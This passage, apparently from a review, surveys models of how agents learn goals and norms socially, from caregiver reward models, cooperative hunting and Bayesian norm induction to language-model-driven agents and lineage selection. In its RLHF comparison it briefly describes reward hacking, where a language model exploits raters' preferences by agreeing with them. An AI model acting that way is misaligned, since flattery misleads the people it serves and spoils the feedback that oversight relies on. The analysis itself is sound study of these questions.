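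### Later work on caregivers

The caregiver in these simulations rewards what she wants to see, without considering how the learner will manage later. Nobody seems to have extended the internalized social reward model itself in 2025 or 2026, but Kleiman-Weiner has turned to the caregiver's side of the problem. *The cognitive science of caregiving* (Gopnik, Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues, 2025) summarizes a talk in which he divides the learner's life into a period with the caregiver and a period alone. In his framework, a good caregiver maximizes the learner's expected utility in the second period, although doing this exactly is generally too hard to compute.

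Sundar, Chandra and Kleiman-Weiner (2025), in *Preparing a learner for an independent future*, built a model along these lines, in which the caregiver plans how to change what the learner believes. When human participants played the caregiver, they preferred improving the learner's knowledge to finishing the task efficiently, but only if the learner could use that knowledge later. If parents behave like this, they may praise children most in the situations that will matter once the children are alone. A small set of examples could then teach more than a random twelfth of the data. Neither project measured whether learners internalized anything.

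Balogh's separate line of work concerns a weakness in how the two rewards combine. Because utility is their sum, a large enough reward from the environment outweighs any predicted disapproval. The boy who expects a scolding of 2 gives the larger piece away when it measures 3, but he would keep it if it measured more than 5. He would have done the same in front of his mother, so the reward model preserves both her influence and its limits.

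In Balogh's simulation, a "child" network can work on its own task or bring water to someone who is thirsty, which earns it thanks worth 3. If the network receives a penalty of c for neglecting the person, it still does better by neglecting them whenever its own task is worth more than 3 + c. A larger penalty only raises this threshold, from 13 with a penalty of 10 to 1,003 with a penalty of 1,000. Balogh therefore uses a veto. The child network learns from a "mother" network how acceptable each action is for the other person, and uses its own reward to choose only among the acceptable actions.

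In one test the water could be poisoned, and the program raised the reward for the network's own task to 6 and then to 60. With the veto, the network poisoned nobody in any of five runs. Without it, the network was still poisoning people in three runs at the end of an earlier phase, even though its judgments of acceptability were correct. One of the runs with the veto kept neglecting people it could have helped, and the test as a whole did not meet the criteria Balogh set in advance. The guarantees also depend on a small world, a handwritten list of harms and a correct model of each action's consequences.

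### Comparison with training on human ratings

Developers of language models use a similar method, as Rong and Kleiman-Weiner point out. In *reinforcement learning from human feedback*, people compare pairs of answers to the same question and say which they prefer. A reward model learns to give each answer a score r that predicts these preferences, usually with the rule

P(first answer preferred) = exp(r₁)/(exp(r₁) + exp(r₂))

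This is the softmax choice rule with a β of 1. If the scores are 2 and 1, the model predicts that 73% of raters will prefer the first answer. The language model is then trained on many more questions than people could rate. The reward model scores its answers in place of the raters, and the language model learns to produce answers that score highly.

| | Internalized social reward model | Training on human ratings |
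|---|---|---|
| Source of feedback | One caregiver | Usually many paid raters |
| What they judge | The learner's actions as it takes them | Finished answers, usually in pairs |
| Other rewards | The environment's | Usually a penalty for drifting far from the original model |
| Role of the reward model later on | The learner keeps it and goes on learning from it | Developers usually release the language model without it |

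Reward hacking takes different forms in the two learners. Comparisons determine only the differences between scores, so adding 0.05 to every score changes none of the predictions. It also doesn't change the behaviour of a language model that gets one score per answer. On the grid, an extra 0.05 at every step would reward the learner for staying out longer. A language model is more likely to exploit what raters like for the wrong reasons, for example by agreeing with them. Developers can respond by collecting new ratings of the model's current answers, but a learner whose caregiver has left can't get new feedback.

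The last row of the table matters most for how the values generalize. After training, a released language model is like the learner with the frozen policy. It has no internal reward to guide it in new situations, though its policy covers far more situations than a grid has. An agent that kept its reward model could adapt further, but it would also have more opportunities to exploit the reward model's errors.

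Both methods also take approval as the standard. *Objective Decoupling in Social Reinforcement Learning* (2026) instead treats social feedback as an unreliable signal of a true reward that the agent can't observe. Its agent learns from frequent feedback from several evaluators and uses a second, much rarer signal only to check which of them to trust. Balogh calculated that if a single voice that approves of everything supplies 37.5% of the training signal, the child network comes to accept neglecting someone who is thirsty, and that at 50% it accepts poisoning.

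A caregiver can correct for some of this because she knows the child and can change her mind about what to praise. *Care, Human Enfeeblement, and the Existential Implications of AGI* (2026) discusses the writer Brian Christian's argument that AI training has been moving towards this kind of relationship, from hand-written behaviour to designed rewards, then to demonstrations and human preferences. The paper objects to the idea that human values are fixed, exist before care and only need to be extracted. In Rong and Kleiman-Weiner's model, the caregiver does have fixed values, and the learner's task is to copy them. A real parent may come to value music because her daughter does, and a model in which values pass only from caregiver to child leaves that out.

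## Forming shared goals and rules while acting together

In most of the models so far, the learner adopts a preference that someone else already has. A group can also settle on a goal that none of its members had beforehand. For example, two friends who don't mind where they eat might end up at a restaurant that neither had in mind when they left home.

Two friends can't coordinate just by predicting each other, because each one's choice depends on the other's and the guessing never ends. *The Paradox of Social Interaction* describes how they can avoid this by each asking what the two of them should do if they were a single agent.

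### How two hunters settle on one stag

*Exploring an Imagined “We” in Human Collective Hunting* (Tang, Gong and colleagues, 2022) turns this idea into a program. Its hunters can't talk, and the stags run faster than they do, so the hunters have to chase the same stag. Each hunter imagines a single mind, "We", that controls the whole team, and tries to infer which stag We is after. The model draws on the philosopher Margaret Gilbert's idea of *joint commitment*, in which people commit themselves to a goal "as a body" and no member can withdraw alone.

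Each hunter repeats three steps.

1. It holds a probability for each stag being We's goal, and draws one stag at random according to those probabilities.
2. It works out how a single controller would move the whole team to catch that stag, and makes its own part of the move.
3. It sees what everyone did, itself included, and updates the probabilities by inverse planning.

Suppose Ann and Ben stand midway between a left stag and a right stag, and both give each stag a probability of 0.5 of being We's target. Ann draws the left stag and steps firmly left, a move that is four times as likely if We is after the left stag as if We is after the right. Ben draws the right stag and steps right, but his step is weaker, only twice as likely if We is after the right stag. Together the two moves favour the left stag by 4 to 2, so both hunters now give it a probability of 2/3.

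If both take firm steps in the next round, three things can happen:

| Stags drawn | Chance of this | Probability of the left stag afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| Both draw left | 4/9 | 0.97 |
| One draws left, the other right | 4/9 | 0.67 |
| Both draw right | 1/9 | 0.11 |

Each shared step to the left makes the next one more likely, so Ben's weak step usually decides the hunt. Counting their own moves as evidence helps the hunters coordinate. If each had followed only the other's move, Ann would have turned right and Ben left, like two people dodging each other in a corridor.

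Both hunters wanted a stag from the start, but the goal of catching the left one is new. It serves the preference they already had, just as turning left at the landing did for the people moving the sofa.

### Comparing the hunters with people

In 2020, Tang and colleagues reported in *Bootstrapping an Imagined We for Cooperation* that the model was workable with two hunters, but they did not compare it with people or with another model. They made both comparisons in 2022. Eleven teams of three students steered hunters chasing one, two or four computer-controlled stags, and the whole team earned a point whenever a hunter touched a stag.

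The comparison model was *reward sharing*, in which hunters learn by trial and error and all receive the same reward. These hunters also predict one another's moves, but they don't represent a joint goal. The researchers trained them separately for each number of stags. The Imagined We hunters reused the movements that the reward-sharing hunters had learned for a single stag, so the two models differed only when the hunters had to choose between stags.

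The reward-sharing teams scored lower with each increase in the number of stags. The Imagined We teams scored about the same throughout, and people did best with four stags. People also had the largest share of long touches, followed by the Imagined We teams and then the reward-sharing teams. Long touches suggest that the hunters have cornered a stag and not just brushed against it, but the researchers chose this measure after seeing the results.

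The evidence that teams concentrated on one target is less clear. The researchers measured how widely each team spread its touches across the stags. With two stags, reward-sharing teams spread their touches most, as expected. With four, the paper's text reports that these teams spread their touches least, but its discussion says they were much less consistent than the others. Either the text contains a mistake or the measure doesn't capture concentration on one target.

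A later study with the same two models, *Joint commitment in human cooperative hunting through an “Imagined We”* (2025), had the programs hunt alongside people in real time. Teams of people and Imagined We hunters did about as well as all-human teams, but adding reward-sharing hunters made teams perform worse. In one demonstration, two people are chasing the same stag when a reward-sharing hunter pursues another, which leads all three to chase different stags.

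The comparison favours Imagined We in one respect, because its designers built in the assumption that the team has exactly one goal, which is most of what the other hunters had to learn. The same assumption may explain why people outscored it when there were four stags. Once two people have a stag under control, the third can go after another, but an Imagined We team always hunts together.

A successful hunt does not prove that the hunters share a goal. *Evolutionary foundations of social identity* describes chimpanzees as acting separately when they hunt monkeys, each joining in when it sees others already chasing. Downes, Forber and Shepherd (2025), in *Cooperation, Cognition, and the Elusive Role of Joint Agency*, argue more generally that some joint action does not require complex cognition. How people respond when cooperation breaks down is better evidence of joint commitment. Tang and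 colleagues cite experiments in which 18-month-olds tried to bring back an adult who had stopped cooperating, while chimpanzees raised by humans carried on alone.

Other people may affect commitment even without a team. Cheng, Zhou and colleagues (2025) had participants pursue one of two equally attractive goals in individual tasks and found that the social setting changed which goal they committed to, when, and how strongly.

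### Working out whether a partner is cooperating

*Coordinate to cooperate or compete* (Kleiman-Weiner, Ho and colleagues, 2016) models players who consider that their partner might be a rival, which an Imagined We hunter never does. Each of two players moves a circle across a grid towards a square of their own colour. A player gains 10 points for reaching the square and loses 1 for every attempted move. The round ends as soon as either player arrives, so both can score only if they arrive on the same turn. In one layout they can do this by going round the sides, but if both try to save moves by cutting through the middle, they collide and only one scores.

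No single move on the grid means "cooperate", so the model defines cooperation as a way of planning. A cooperating player imagines a group agent that controls both circles and maximises

U(group) = w × U(player 1) + (1 − w) × U(player 2)

where w sets how much player 1 counts. She then makes her own part of the group's plan. A competing player maximises her own points, on the assumption that the other player will head for his square and ignore her.

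After each round, she uses Bayes' rule to infer which kind of plan her partner was following. Suppose a cooperator would take the side route 90% of the time and a competitor 20% of the time. If she starts with even odds, seeing him take the side route once raises the probability that he is cooperating to 0.82, and seeing it again raises it to 0.95. She can then respond with a simple strategy, such as cooperating for as long as he seems to. In a layout where both kinds of plan lead to the same moves, she learns nothing about his intentions.

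The players may also develop a rule about who gives way. In another layout, one player has to walk round the other and ends up with 7 points, while the one who waits gets 9. If w is 0.5, the group agent is indifferent, and each player may wait for the other to move. If player 2 then goes round once, a value of w above 0.5 explains this better. With w at 0.6, the group agent values player 2 going round at 0.6 × 9 + 0.4 × 7 = 8.2 and player 1 going round at 7.8, so both players now expect player 2 to go round again. They carry this expectation into new layouts. A player who waits for the other to give way can therefore gain a lasting advantage, even though neither player began with a rule that favoured her.

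Sometimes the options are equally good for both players, such as circling an obstacle clockwise or anticlockwise. In these cases, the model makes a joint move more likely if the players have made it before, but this habit does not transfer to other layouts.

Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues had pairs of strangers play these games online in real time, which let them study planning and strategy together. Most earlier experiments on cooperation gave people a table of payoffs with one option for cooperating and one for competing. Even after a lot of training, many people don't look at the payoffs that matter most in these tables.

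### Inferring a community's rules

A newcomer to an established group has to learn rules that apply to many people at once. *Learning and Sustaining Shared Normative Systems via Bayesian Rule Induction in Markov Games* (Oldenburg and Zhi-Xuan, 2024) simulates this in a *Markov game*, where several agents act at every step, their actions together change the state of the world, and each agent receives its own reward. The agents gather apples, which regrow faster when other apples are growing nearby and more slowly as the river gets dirtier. The group therefore does badly if everyone picks freely and nobody cleans the river.

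Some rules are prohibitions, such as not taking apples from another agent's territory. Others are obligations, such as cleaning the river if you are a cleaner and it is more than 30% polluted. An agent that believes in a rule loses utility by breaking it:

U = own reward − Σ P(rule) × cost of breaking it

The sum covers the rules that the step breaks. An apple adds 1 to the step's value, moving subtracts 0.01, and breaking a prohibition subtracts 1 multiplied by the probability that the rule exists. An agent that gives the territory rule a probability of 0.05 therefore values stepping onto a neighbour's apple at 1 − 0.01 − 0.05 = 0.94. An agent certain of the rule would value the same step at −0.01. In the experiments, the agents use a simpler method. They either obey a rule only once its probability reaches 0.95, or draw a set of rules at random and obey it for a while, much as the hunters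 draw a stag.

The learner assumes that everyone else knows the rules and mostly keeps them while pursuing their own interests, so it can treat an otherwise unexplained sacrifice as evidence of a rule. For example, an agent might take a neighbour's apple or walk round it. If there is no rule against taking it, taking the apple is worth 1 more than walking round, and the softmax rule with a β of 1 gives a 27% chance of walking round. If there is a rule, the two moves are worth the same and the chance is 50%. Each detour therefore multiplies the odds that the rule exists by 0.50/0.27, or about 1.9. Starting from a probability of 0.05, the learner needs ten detours to pass 0.95.

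The learner pools its evidence about the agents, as the visitor to the tea-drinking village did, so those ten detours can come from any mixture of them.

Oldenburg and Zhi-Xuan gave the learner 68 candidate rules, which form about 3 × 10²⁰ possible sets. The learner can't evaluate them all, so it uses a form of variational approximation, updating the probability of each rule separately, as if no other rule existed.

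In 13 simulation runs, a learner watched three experienced agents that followed five rules. It learned most of the rules within 300 steps, whereas programs that learn norms by trial and error have needed millions. But it started with a good model of its world, a built-in willingness to comply, and a short list of possible rules that included the correct ones. It also did poorly on the farmer's duty to pay the cleaner, which it gave an average probability of only 0.4. The farmer had to chase the cleaner to pay and often failed, so the learner concluded that there was no such duty.

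The learner also accepted many rules that didn't exist. By the end of a run it had accepted 83% of the real rules, but only 32% of the rules it had accepted were real. Some of the false ones came from coincidence. The river never became very dirty because the agents kept cleaning it, and the learner inferred that moving was forbidden when pollution was above 55%. Others came from updating each rule separately. Cleaning the river at 42% pollution fits a threshold of 30%, 35% or 40%, but a learner that considered the rules together would need only one of them to explain it.

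Still, the rules helped the group. When the experienced agents followed all five, the group's total reward kept rising and few orchards dried up. Without rules, the orchards dried up quickly. Cleaning seems to have helped most, while the ban on picking apples where few were growing made little difference.

### Passing rules on and inventing new ones

Oldenburg and Zhi-Xuan tested whether rules last longer than the agents that follow them by simulating groups of six in which each agent died at a fixed age and a novice replaced it. Three experienced agents supplied the rules at the start. The ban on over-picking persisted even when agents lived for only 50 steps, while obligations faded even with lifespans of 600 steps.

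This is partly because each obligation applied to a single role. A young cleaner had only one other cleaner to learn from, but could learn a general prohibition from all five of the other agents. The agents also drew a new set of rules every 10 steps. An agent that gives an obligation a probability of 0.8 will include it in three draws in a row only 51% of the time, so it will often abandon a task that takes 30 steps. Observers then become less sure that the obligation exists, because the agent appears to have ignored it.

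Random draws can also create rules. In another experiment, three learners started with no experienced agents to watch, and all three gave each of the 68 rules a probability of 0.05. On average, an agent's first draw therefore contained 68 × 0.05 = 3.4 rules that nobody else was following. If one of these rules led the agent to avoid certain apples, the others took this as evidence of a rule and became more likely to draw it themselves. Over 300 steps, the three agents came to agree on some of the rules, just as Ann and Ben settled on a stag.

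Many of the rules the agents agreed on were useless. "Clean the river" emerged for one role in what appear to be 8 of the 13 runs, though the published table gives the figure as "0.61%". "Don't move when facing east" emerged in about 6. Because the agents lose utility by breaking any rule they believe in, they have no reason to drop a useless one. Oldenburg and Zhi-Xuan expect agents would settle on better rules if they were more strategic about which to obey. They also cite work suggesting that pointless rules can help stabilise a system of norms.

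### When there is no shared goal or rule

At the start of that last experiment, each of the three learners wrongly assumed that the others knew a set of rules. The assumption became true because all three made it. In Imagined We, the We likewise exists only once the hunters act as if it already did.

The assumption can do harm when only one side makes it. Suppose Ben has no interest in teamwork and always steps towards the stag on the right. Ann takes his moves as evidence about what We wants, and within a few rounds she will probably be chasing that stag too. Ben has then chosen the team's goal without giving hers any weight. If Ann instead has two such partners who chase different stags, their moves cancel out. Her own moves then decide what she infers, and she becomes increasingly sure that We wants whichever stag she happened to draw first.

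A learner can protect itself by including other possibilities among its hypotheses, as Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues' players do with competition. *Theory of Minds* (Shum, Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues, 2019) extends the inference to larger groups, where an observer must infer who is on whose side from a few noisy observations. A learner that considers more possibilities needs more evidence before it can commit itself. Ann and Ben settled quickly because neither questioned whether the other was a partner.

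Learning rules is similarly difficult in a divided community. If half of the agents respect territory and the other half don't know the rule, the evidence in the detour example almost exactly cancels out. The learner stays near its starting probability of 0.05 and never discovers that there are two groups. It would do better if it modeled hidden groups, like those in Taylor-Davies and colleagues' model, and let each group have its own rules.

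### Is following a norm a new goal?

An obligation in Oldenburg and Zhi-Xuan's model gives the agent a new goal in the sense used here. When the river gets too dirty, the agent stops gathering apples and plans how to clean it, with a reward of 1 for succeeding. A prohibition, however, only limits how the agent may pursue the goals it already has.

Learning either kind of rule changes only the agent's beliefs about which rules hold. It still wants apples as much as before, and its willingness to obey rules is fixed from the start, like the wish to match loved ones in the model of moral learning. If the boy with the cake serves guests first because he believes that people in his town do, he should stop when he moves to a town where hosts serve themselves first. Oldenburg and Zhi-Xuan acknowledge that they studied how agents learn what the rules are, not how agents come to care about them. They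 suggest that punishment might contribute to both, by showing that a rule exists and by giving agents a reason to follow it.

Joint goals raise the question of what group members owe one another. On Gilbert's account, people who have made a joint commitment may demand that the others carry on. *Contractualist Moral Cognition* describes the philosopher Raimo Tuomela's distinction between thinking as a private person and thinking as a member of a group. In *Intentional cooperation*, Blomberg argues that joint intentional action requires people to act as if to achieve the goal of a single, properly working body, and that acting as if one were part of a single agent is not enough.

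The hunting model does not represent such demands. If Ben turned towards the stag on the right halfway through a chase, Ann would lower her probability that We wanted the left one, and if he kept going she might follow him, whereas a toddler in the experiments that Tang and colleagues cite would have tried to get him to come back.

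## Taking goals from language

Tang and colleagues' hunters couldn't talk, so each had to work out the team's goal from how the others moved. Talking is usually quicker, and a speaker can describe a goal that nobody present has ever pursued.

### Turning descriptions into goals

An *autotelic agent* is an artificial agent that generates its own goals and learns to reach them. Colas, Karch and colleagues built one called IMAGINE, which gets its first goals from descriptions of what it has done (*Language as a Cognitive Tool to Imagine Goals in Curiosity-Driven Exploration*, 2020).

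IMAGINE acts in a flat simulated world of animals, plants, furniture, food and water. It can move and grasp things. Animals grow if it brings them food or water, but plants grow only with water. A second program plays the part of a caregiver, but never rewards IMAGINE or gives it instructions.

1. The agent picks a goal at random from those it knows, and the partner puts the necessary objects in the scene. At the very beginning the agent knows no goals, so it just moves about.
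2. When the attempt ends, the partner describes what the agent has achieved, for example "you grasp red door". The agent removes the "you" and adds "grasp red door" to its list of goals.
3. The agent uses the descriptions to train a reward function, which judges whether a scene matches a sentence. Sentences the partner used count as matches, and known goals the partner didn't mention count as non-matches.
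4. The agent practises by reinforcement learning, using its own reward function in place of a reward from outside.

Like Rong and Kleiman-Weiner's internalized social reward model, this reward function lets the agent keep learning without the partner. But it predicts what the partner would say about a scene, not whether the partner would approve. The partner influences the agent's goals only by mentioning some outcomes and not others. The agent picks its goals at random, so it has no preferences among them.

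### Inventing new goals

After several thousand attempts, IMAGINE also starts to make up goals. If two sentences on its list differ by a single word, it treats the two words as interchangeable. Given "grasp red lion" and "grow red lion", for example, it turns "grasp green tree" into "grow green tree", which the partner has never said. From then on, about half of the goals it picks are imagined.

The same swap can also produce impossible goals, such as turning "grasp red lamp" into "grow red lamp". Only 45% of the imagined goals were achievable. The agents tried to grow furniture by bringing it supplies, which Colas and colleagues compare to a child trying to feed a doll.

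Imagining goals also taught the agents to grow plants, which the partner had never described. The partner never mentioned 64 of the 256 achievable goals, and 48 of those 64 involve growing plants or living things in general. Before it began to imagine goals, an agent asked to grow a plant brought food as often as water, as it would for an animal. But its reward function had apparently learned from animals what growing looks like, and it rewarded the agent only for bringing water. By practising "grow green tree" and similar goals, the agent gradually learned to bring plants water.

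Agents that imagined goals succeeded in 76% of attempts at the 64 unmentioned goals, compared with 51% for agents that didn't. Because three quarters of these goals involve growing things, learning to water plants probably accounts for much of the difference. The imagining agents also explored more, and more often did things an observer would take to be purposeful, whether or not they were trying to do them.

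Practising goals made of random words did not improve success on the unmentioned goals, and the benefit of imagined goals disappeared when the researchers made more of them impossible. The agent's design also mattered. Its network examined each object separately and in the same way, which made it easier to apply what it had learned about lions to trees. Agents with a policy network that took in the whole scene at once succeeded in about 15% of attempts, with or without imagination.

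Agents that imagined goals and had a partner for only the first tenth of training still did better than agents that had a partner throughout but didn't imagine goals. When the researchers spread the same amount of contact over all of training, the imagining agents did only as well as those that didn't imagine goals. Colas and colleagues see a parallel with children, who need less attention as they grow up, but all their evidence comes from simulation.

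### Language models as a source of goals

IMAGINE can invent only slight variations on what its partner has said. In *Augmenting Autotelic Agents with Large Language Models*, Colas, Teodorescu and colleagues (2023) replaced the partner with ChatGPT, which they used as a crude model of the interests and common sense people pick up from their culture. Their agent, LMA3, acts in a kitchen described entirely in text.

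After each attempt, the language model reads the record and lists up to ten goals that the agent achieved. After 4,000 attempts, it starts suggesting new goals, each made up of two to four goals the agent has already reached. It also judges whether the agent has succeeded. The resulting goals, such as hiding an object or cooking two red ingredients, can be more abstract than IMAGINE's.

Nobody wrote a list of goals for LMA3, but the researchers wrote examples for the language model to follow, and they tried to steer the agent towards more creative goals by changing those examples. The kitchen was also the same in every attempt, so what the agent learned might not work in another one. Using a single language model to suggest the goals and judge the results is also risky, because if it counts a failure as a success, the agent will learn to repeat the failure.

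More recent agents use a language model to choose their actions as well. *LLM Agents Beyond Utility* (2025), for example, extends one such agent so that it can write its own tasks.

Designs like these often assume that a language model's judgments of what is worth doing resemble a person's. *Language Model Goal Selection Differs from Humans' in a Self-Directed Learning Task* (Molinaro, August and colleagues, 2026) compared five language models with 175 people in a potion-brewing game. On each of 144 turns, the player chose one of six potions and guessed its recipe, a sequence of two or four ingredients. The researchers did not pay people for learning recipes or tell them there would be a test at the end.

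People gradually worked out different recipes and got 64% right on the test. During the game, GPT-5 and Qwen3 32B were more successful than people at brewing their chosen potions, but did worse on the test because they tended to find one recipe and keep using it. Gemini 2.5 Pro chose goals more like people do, but its 50 runs did not reproduce the variety among people. All five models were further from the most similar person than people were from one another. Telling two of the models to act like the student participants made little difference.

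Molinaro and colleagues acknowledge that newer models might behave differently, and a potion game is a limited test. But the result suggests that an agent that takes its goals from a language model may pursue a narrower range of goals than people would.

### Changing a goal when somebody asks

IMAGINE's partner never asks it to do anything. By contrast, *Goal Formation through Interaction in the Situation Calculus* (De Giacomo and Lespérance, 2020) models an agent whose goals can change when someone else makes a proposal. The situation calculus is a logic for describing how actions change the world.

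In De Giacomo and Lespérance's example, Fred wants to play cards or watch a film, and Barney suggests watching a film or having tea in the garden. The film is on both lists, cards only on Fred's, tea only on Barney's, and a fourth possibility, going out, on neither. Fred can keep or discard each of the four, so he can respond in 2⁴ = 16 ways. De Giacomo and Lespérance call these ways *relational styles*, which come from a model that psychiatrists developed for family therapy.

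| How Fred responds | What he now wants to do |
|---|---|
| Keeps his own proposals | Play cards or watch a film |
| Accepts Barney's proposals instead | Watch a film or have tea |
| Keeps only what they both proposed | Watch a film |
| Rejects everything Barney proposed | Play cards or go out |
| Rejects everything either of them proposed | Go out |

The second row follows a three-part rule. Fred first drops his own goal. He then looks for the most specific wider goal that his old goal served and that Barney's proposal doesn't rule out. Here, that wider goal is to do some activity. Finally, he adopts Barney's proposal as a way to achieve the wider goal, with the same priority as the goal he dropped. If he later gives up on doing any activity, he also drops the goal of a film or tea.

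De Giacomo and Lespérance prove that after the exchange Fred always has the goal that his style prescribes, and that he will pursue it if he is pursuing the wider goal and the new one is compatible with what he knows and with his more important goals. These proofs cover every case the logic's axioms allow, whereas a simulation could show what happens only in the cases its designer tries, and a probabilistic model could estimate how likely Fred is to agree. Such proofs would be useful to a designer who wanted to be sure that no request could displace an assistant's higher-priority goals.

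The proofs apply to the formulas as written, which may differ from what their author meant. In the example, each man's goal is to *eventually* do one of two things. The paper concludes that if Fred keeps only what they both proposed, he will want to watch a film. But an evening of cards followed by tea would satisfy both goals without a film, unless another axiom limited them to one activity.

The logic also doesn't determine which style Fred will use. De Giacomo and Lespérance cite experiments in which people used all 16 styles, most often keeping their own proposals or what both sides proposed. A fuller model could therefore give each style a probability and use the logic to work out what follows from it. De Giacomo and Lespérance leave open how a person's style depends on the situation, and they have not tried the account in an application.

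### Acting by completing a pattern

Fred already has a goal when Barney speaks, and the logic doesn't explain where he got it. Leibo and colleagues try to explain where such goals come from in their theory of appropriateness, published in its current form in March 2026. They model a person as a memory and a network that works like a large language model. The network has learned the person's culture and continues whatever text it is given.

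In one example, Alice sees an apple and a banana, and remembers that she is hungry and likes apples. The network receives this information and a question about what Alice does next, and the most likely continuation is that she eats the apple. The model then adds the whole episode to her memory. If she had also remembered that her friend Bob asked her to save the apple for him, the likely continuation would be that she eats the banana. Her memory doesn't need to include the fact that people don't eat plates, because the network already contains that knowledge.

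A goal also enters the process as part of the text. If the text includes the aim of maximising quarterly profits, a network trained on business writing will continue with the sort of action that business writers recommend. Alice can also list her options, consider their consequences and choose the best. Leibo and colleagues regard this as a procedure that some communities teach and enforce, for instance when a journal rejects an economist's paper for breaking the rules of expected utility.

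### Preferences as a result of interaction

The same process produces preferences. Someone who has been to rock concerts with her friends may conclude that she is the kind of person who likes rock music. That conclusion becomes part of the text the next time she chooses what to listen to, which makes her more likely to choose rock, and that choice adds another memory that supports the conclusion. If her early friends had liked jazz, she might have developed an equally consistent taste for jazz. On this account, her preference is a conclusion she draws from her experience and her social groups, and she keeps revising it.

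Leibo and colleagues cite several findings to support this account. People come to like things merely because they are familiar, and they rate their lives as less satisfying after writing about bad memories. Expert bow makers among the Hadza, a hunting people, did not know about some of the trade-offs in bow design, and most of those in the study gave reasons such as "it is the Hadza way". This suggests they were following a tradition rather than calculating which bow would work best. But a person with a utility function could also sensibly follow a tradition if working out a better design would take years.

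In a utility model of the boy with the cake, his mother's scolding subtracts 2 from the value of keeping the larger piece. The theory of appropriateness instead treats the scolding as an event he remembers, without assigning it a number. The memory makes giving the piece to the guest a more likely continuation. If his sister overhears the scolding, she may change her behaviour too. Bayesian models of norm learning can also represent an onlooker who learns a rule.

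Leibo and colleagues also argue that methods for inferring a utility function from behaviour can't account for someone who moves from rock to electronic music, because those methods assume that the function stays the same. This criticism is fair for the simplest versions of inverse planning, but Moutoussis and colleagues' model lets tastes change, and so does Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues' model of moral learning. These models fix only the rule for changing tastes, such as averaging one's own taste with a peer's. Leibo and colleagues don't need a separate rule, because the network determines how tastes change, but this makes it harder to predict how far a taste will move.

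### Can the theory be tested?

In a single situation, nobody can tell whether someone is completing a pattern or following a utility function. Suppose Alice's network gives the apple a probability of 0.88 and the banana 0.12. A softmax chooser with a β of 1 will choose with the same probabilities if the apple's utility is higher by ln(0.88/0.12), or about 2. A modeller can always work backwards from probabilities to utilities in this way.

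The two approaches can make different predictions when the situation changes. In a utility model, the weights on features carry over. In the theory of appropriateness, choices depend on what kind of situation Alice thinks she is in and what kind of person she thinks she is. The theory therefore predicts that reminding a judge that she is also a mother may change her decision, even if she learns nothing new about the case. The Bayesian models described so far don't predict this, because the reminder isn't evidence about anything they represent. Their designers could add weights that vary with a person's role, but the prediction would count only if they did so before seeing the results.

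Leibo and colleagues distinguish explicit norms, which people can put into words and have to keep in mind, from implicit norms, which repetition has built into the network. This distinction also implies that a distracting task should disrupt a rule someone has just learned more than one she has practised for years, even if she is equally sure of both. In Oldenburg and Zhi-Xuan's model, each rule has only a probability, so two rules with the same probability should hold up equally well. However, almost any theory of habits predicts that practised rules will survive distraction better.

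The theory also holds that argument does not change implicit norms. This claim is harder to test without an independent way of telling which norms are implicit. In Rottman and colleagues' first experiment, described earlier, children formed lasting moral beliefs after hearing a principle, often without realising where the beliefs had come from. If these beliefs were implicit, they formed with surprisingly little repetition. But the theory's defenders could call them explicit, because the children had heard the principle in words.

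In two formal conjectures, Leibo and colleagues predict that groups with established norms will keep them and that newcomers will adopt them. These conjectures are less useful as tests because Oldenburg and Zhi-Xuan's Bayesian learners also kept and adopted norms in simulation, at least with some prohibitions.

Leibo and colleagues claim that the theory explains everything that rational-choice theories explain. If so, no experiment on those phenomena could favour one over the other. A theorist who can choose Alice's memories after seeing what she did will always find some that make her action likely, just as an economist could make it likely by adjusting Alice's tastes.

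Evidence could disprove a version of the theory that specified the network, the memories and the questions in advance. For example, Leibo and colleagues say that a language model trained only on material from 1950 would absorb very different norms about gender and authority from one trained on material from 2025. Researchers could train the 1950 model and compare its answers with surveys from that time.

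The potion game is a partial test of this kind, although Molinaro and colleagues did not design it as one. Leibo and colleagues assume that a language model trained on enough text is a good proxy for what adults in a culture share, as long as differences between individuals don't matter. In the potion game, language models were poor proxies for people. A defender of the theory could reasonably reply that it is about customary situations, and brewing imaginary potions isn't one. They could add that the simulated players had no memories of a life outside the game, and that companies train their chatbots to do more than continue text. But they would then have to specify which situations and which language models would be a fair test.

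Leibo and colleagues respond to two other objections. One is that the theory ignores incentives. They agree that people respond to pay and status, and argue that completing a pattern can produce the same response. The other is that the theory depicts people as controlled by their culture. They reply that each person belongs to several groups, and that the situation affects which identity a person acts on.

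The second reply doesn't settle what happens when two identities conflict. Huckleberry Finn has learned that people like him return runaway slaves, and that friends don't betray each other. Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues' model can weigh his attachment to Jim against his other values, but the modeller must first choose a number for the attachment. In the theory of appropriateness, the outcome depends on which continuation the network assigns a higher probability to. Almost everyone around Huck would return Jim, so the theory has to explain why the pattern of friendship should prevail.

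## Shaping AI agents' goals through social feedback

Huck has to choose between two things he learned from other people, and an AI agent can face a similar choice. Suppose a user asks an assistant to send a document to someone who may not be authorised to see it. Sending it would complete the task but might break a confidentiality rule. The assistant's designer could decide in advance how to weigh the task against the rule, or could let the assistant learn from how people react. Two studies from November 2026 explore the second option, one with a mathematical model and small neural networks, the other with language models.

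### Copying the agents that people reward

In *Alignment by Socialization*, Brennan, Lo and Zhao (2026) imagine a large population of copies of one agent, which they call a lineage. In each generation, all the copies face the same situation, and each either does the task or keeps to the rule. People then reward one of the two choices, the same one for every copy. Each copy that made the rewarded choice produces m copies for the next generation, and the others produce none. Brennan and colleagues have in mind training runs that carry only successful copies forward, and customers who go back to an assistant that did well and drop one that didn't.

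Suppose people reward the task in four generations out of five and the rule in the fifth, m is 2, and the lineage starts with 100 copies.

| Share of copies that do the task | Growth when people reward the task | Growth when people reward the rule | Copies after five generations |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | × 2 | × 0 | 0 |
| 90% | × 1.8 | × 0.2 | 210 |
| 80% | × 1.6 | × 0.4 | 262 |
| 50% | × 1 | × 1 | 100 |

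The best share is 80%, the same as the share of generations in which people reward the task. This holds in general. If people reward the task with probability p and a share f of the copies does it, the average growth rate is

log m + p log f + (1 − p) log(1 − f)

Setting the slope to zero gives p/f = (1 − p)/(1 − f), so f = p. If people never reward the task in some situation, p is 0 and the lineage does best by never doing the task there.

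A copy in the 80% lineage earns a reward 68% of the time (0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2), compared with 80% for a copy that always does the task. The mixture does better for the lineage only because a single verdict applies to all copies at once. If each customer judged their own copy separately, the lineage would grow by a factor of 1.6 per generation by always doing the task, compared with 1.36 under the mixture.

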